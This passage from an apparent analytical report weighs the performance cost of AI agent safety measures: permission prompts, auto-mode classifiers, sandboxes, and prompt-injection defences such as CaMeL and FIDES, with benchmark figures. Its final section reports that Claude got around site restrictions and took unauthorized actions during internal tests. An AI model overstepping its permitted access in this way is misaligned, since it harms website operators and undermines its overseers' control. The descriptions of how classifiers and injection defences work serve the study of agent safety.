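With $u=5\%$ and $d=20\%$, the tax is 21%. A test with no time limit would report only the 5%.

### Prompts avoided and false alarms

Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At ten seconds per prompt, going from 50 prompts to 8 would save seven minutes. But if the user has gone home, a single prompt can hold up the work until morning, so for unattended work, whether there are any prompts matters more than how many. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders, but now runs without interruption in auto mode.

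Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. If auto mode caused the whole difference, approving actions by hand had been reducing these customers' pull requests by 20%. However, teams that produce a lot of code may be quicker to adopt a new mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value. The figure also doesn't measure how much time permission prompts waste on work other than programming.

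Anthropic measured the classifier's false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about the actions the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%. If a long run sends 500 harmless actions to the classifier, we'd expect two false alarms, with an 87% chance of at least one if they are independent. With the first filter alone, we'd expect about 43, and the run would typically reach the limit of twenty denials before it was half finished.

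After a false alarm in auto mode, the agent usually loses one step and finds another route. Anthropic is stricter in its own model evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so a false positive stops the agent from finishing the task.

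The 0.4% may be too low for open-ended work. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the text the agent has read, and it treats anything the user hasn't asked for as unauthorised. A request to make six tests pass implies most of the necessary steps, but a request to find the best outline implies very few. The classifier might therefore block a sensible action because the reason for it is in a paper the classifier never receives. On the other hand, comparing papers involves few actions that could damage anything. Running the classifier on records of research sessions would show which effect is larger.

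Asking for approval may sometimes improve the work. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. People evidently think about plans but approve most individual commands without much thought, though a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Asking for approval of a research plan could therefore be worth the delay, even though the plan is much harder to verify than a command.

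Prompts for individual commands also seem to stop few dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But if the result is roughly right, replacing these prompts with a classifier reduces delay and risk.

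Anthropic sets a firmer boundary for general office work than for programming. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. Programmers can usually judge whether a command is safe to approve, but Anthropic doesn't expect this of other office workers. Much office work is harder to check than code, so the stricter limit here falls on harder-to-verify work, but Anthropic set it because of the users' expertise, not because the results are harder to check.

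### Scores with and without tools

Some developers publish a model's scores both with and without tools, which gives a rough idea of how much a task depends on access to tools. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 64.5 with tools and 59.0 without, a loss of 9%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On another test, Chartography, Fable 5.1 scored 86.2 with tools and 42.6 without, a loss of 51%.

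Graders can check the answers on both tests, so even checkable work can depend heavily on tools. Averaging the two losses would hide the difference between them, and a developer who tested only on Humanity's Last Exam would conclude that tools hardly matter.

Removing all tools is more restrictive than most sandboxes, which still let the agent run programs and read local files. If a task only requires the model to write and run its own code, the model could lose half its score without tools but nothing in a sandbox. A sandbox without internet access could lower the score as much as removing every tool if the task needs a web search. A developer would have to remove the tools one at a time to predict how much a particular sandbox would lower the score.

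### Plans that the agent can't revise

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will follow them. CaMeL, a defence from 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. A planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or web pages. Its output can fill a blank in the program or determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step.

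This works for a request such as "summarise my last three emails and send the summary to a colleague", because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain, but not for "do everything on the to-do list in this email". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call the first kind of task data-independent and the second data-dependent.

A related defence, FIDES, was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office and travel tasks that software can grade. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it, with the safety tax in brackets. With "checks only", the agent reads everything, but software blocks risky actions that untrusted text could have influenced. With "text hidden", the agent can pass untrusted text along but can't read it. FIDES adds a second model that answers questions about the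 hidden text, and lets the agent look at the text itself. The last two columns are for versions without the checks.

| Tasks | No defence | Checks only | Text hidden | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 (51%) | 47.5 (37%) | 63.5 (15%) |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 (−4%) | 43.0 (39%) | 50.0 (29%) |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 (62%) | 57.4 (42%) | 65.0 (34%) |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 (79%) | 38.1 (59%) | 63.8 (32%) |

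The same checks produce anything from a slight gain to a 79% loss, even though all the tasks are checkable. Travel tasks may have avoided a loss because more of them end with a recommendation than with a booking or payment. They still lost more than a third of their score when the agent couldn't read the text, so which kind of work loses most depends on the restriction.

AgentDojo isn't a good test of whether data-dependent tasks lose the most, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require it. For example, an agent might learn at a checkout page that it has to log in first. The four main models completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks without a defence, and none of the tasks with CaMeL.

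Other defences that decide too much in advance also did badly. One of them, Tool Filter, begins by removing the tools that a task doesn't seem to need. It reduced GPT-4o's score from 53% to 8%, because it often removed tools that later proved essential. The score was 30% with DRIFT, which also begins with a plan but can approve some departures from it.

These tasks also involve more tools than AgentDojo's and average seven steps instead of three or four. The added length and complexity probably explain some of the losses, but they are less likely to explain CaMeL's score of zero. CaMeL's planning model has to write down every step before it receives the information that determines what those steps should be.

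The models in that comparison are old, and a stronger planner can foresee more. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to teams of agents and found that the loss of usefulness tends to shrink as models improve, and is modest for the strongest. But even an excellent planner can't include a step it could learn about only by reading the text.

### Approvals and repeated attempts

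An agent can still complete a task after an action is blocked if it can ask for permission. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ human approvals. Suppose an agent is given ten tasks. Six need no approval, two need one, one needs three, and the agent fails the last regardless. Its completion rate is 60% with no approvals, 80% with at most one and 90% with at most three.

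Earlier studies found that strict defences reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues point out that those studies compared a defended agent that could never ask for approval with an undefended one that didn't need it. Some of the tasks that seemed impossible under the defences only needed a person's approval.

They also reduced the number of approvals by telling the agent the security rules, so that it could plan with them in mind. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving each job. This agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and it needed none on a set of data-independent web tasks. They assumed that the user would approve every blocked action in a successful run, and they didn't count the time it takes to decide whether an email is trustworthy.

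Repeated attempts can also recover some of the performance lost to restrictions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed plans to agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. The planning model has to predict what might appear, such as a cookie banner, and write a branch for each possibility. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and the system processed 1.88 times as much text as the undefended agent.

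Foerster and colleagues report that fixed plans keep up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks without this defence. With fixed plans, it solved 57% of them within five attempts, but only 28% on the first. The higher figure applies only when someone can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. Scripts check this for these tasks, but a researcher choosing among outlines has no comparable check.

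The loss is therefore 43% for a user who can check the results and retry, and up to 72% for one who has to accept the first attempt. The 72% figure overstates the loss, because the undefended agent wouldn't solve all 109 tasks again on a fresh attempt. If it solved 80% of them, the loss without a check would be 64%, still 21 percentage points more than with one. The restriction and the tasks are the same in both cases, so the gap comes from whether the user can recognise a success.

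This is some of the more direct evidence that safety restrictions hinder hard-to-verify work more than checkable work, though retrying won't help if the task needs a step the planner couldn't have known about.

Hard-to-verify work doesn't always require an agent to choose its steps based on what it reads. An agent with a fixed plan can have a second model read three outlines and pass that model's recommendation to the user, because the steps are the same whatever the outlines contain. In a literature search, the agent finds out which papers to read next from the papers it has already read. Foerster and colleagues regard this kind of dependence on data as the main limit on what fixed plans can do.

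### Prescribed research workflows

A prescribed workflow is a milder restriction than a fixed plan because it sets the order of the stages but lets the agent read everything and adjust the details. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues' research agents did worse with a prescribed workflow than without one, even though a computer scored their results. One possible reason, based on Li and colleagues' experiments, is that an agent often can't tell what to do next until it has seen the last result.

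Neither study compares prescribed and free workflows on research that experts have to judge. A shopping errand also has a definite goal, which a research project may lack. A workflow could help more when the goal is vague by making the agent check a claim or consider an alternative it would otherwise skip. Experimenters could test this by giving the same agents both checkable and expert-judged research, with and without the workflow, and letting some of them abandon it when they have a good reason.

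### Withdrawing access to the live web

Developers sometimes remove access that their own staff have been using. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has estimated how much work it has lost to the suspension.

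Anthropic had already tightened its procedures after incidents earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. A pause like this delays all of a team's work, whether or not the results can be checked automatically.

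The October suspension is likely to affect some evaluations much more than others. Coding tests that run on a closed machine can continue as before, while tests of web research must be postponed or run on saved copies of websites. Saved copies make repeated runs easier to compare because the pages don't change. But the agent can find only what somebody thought to save, so the test can't measure how well it finds sources that nobody expected. Scores from before and after the suspension may not be comparable, which would make it harder to tell whether a later model is better at open-ended research.
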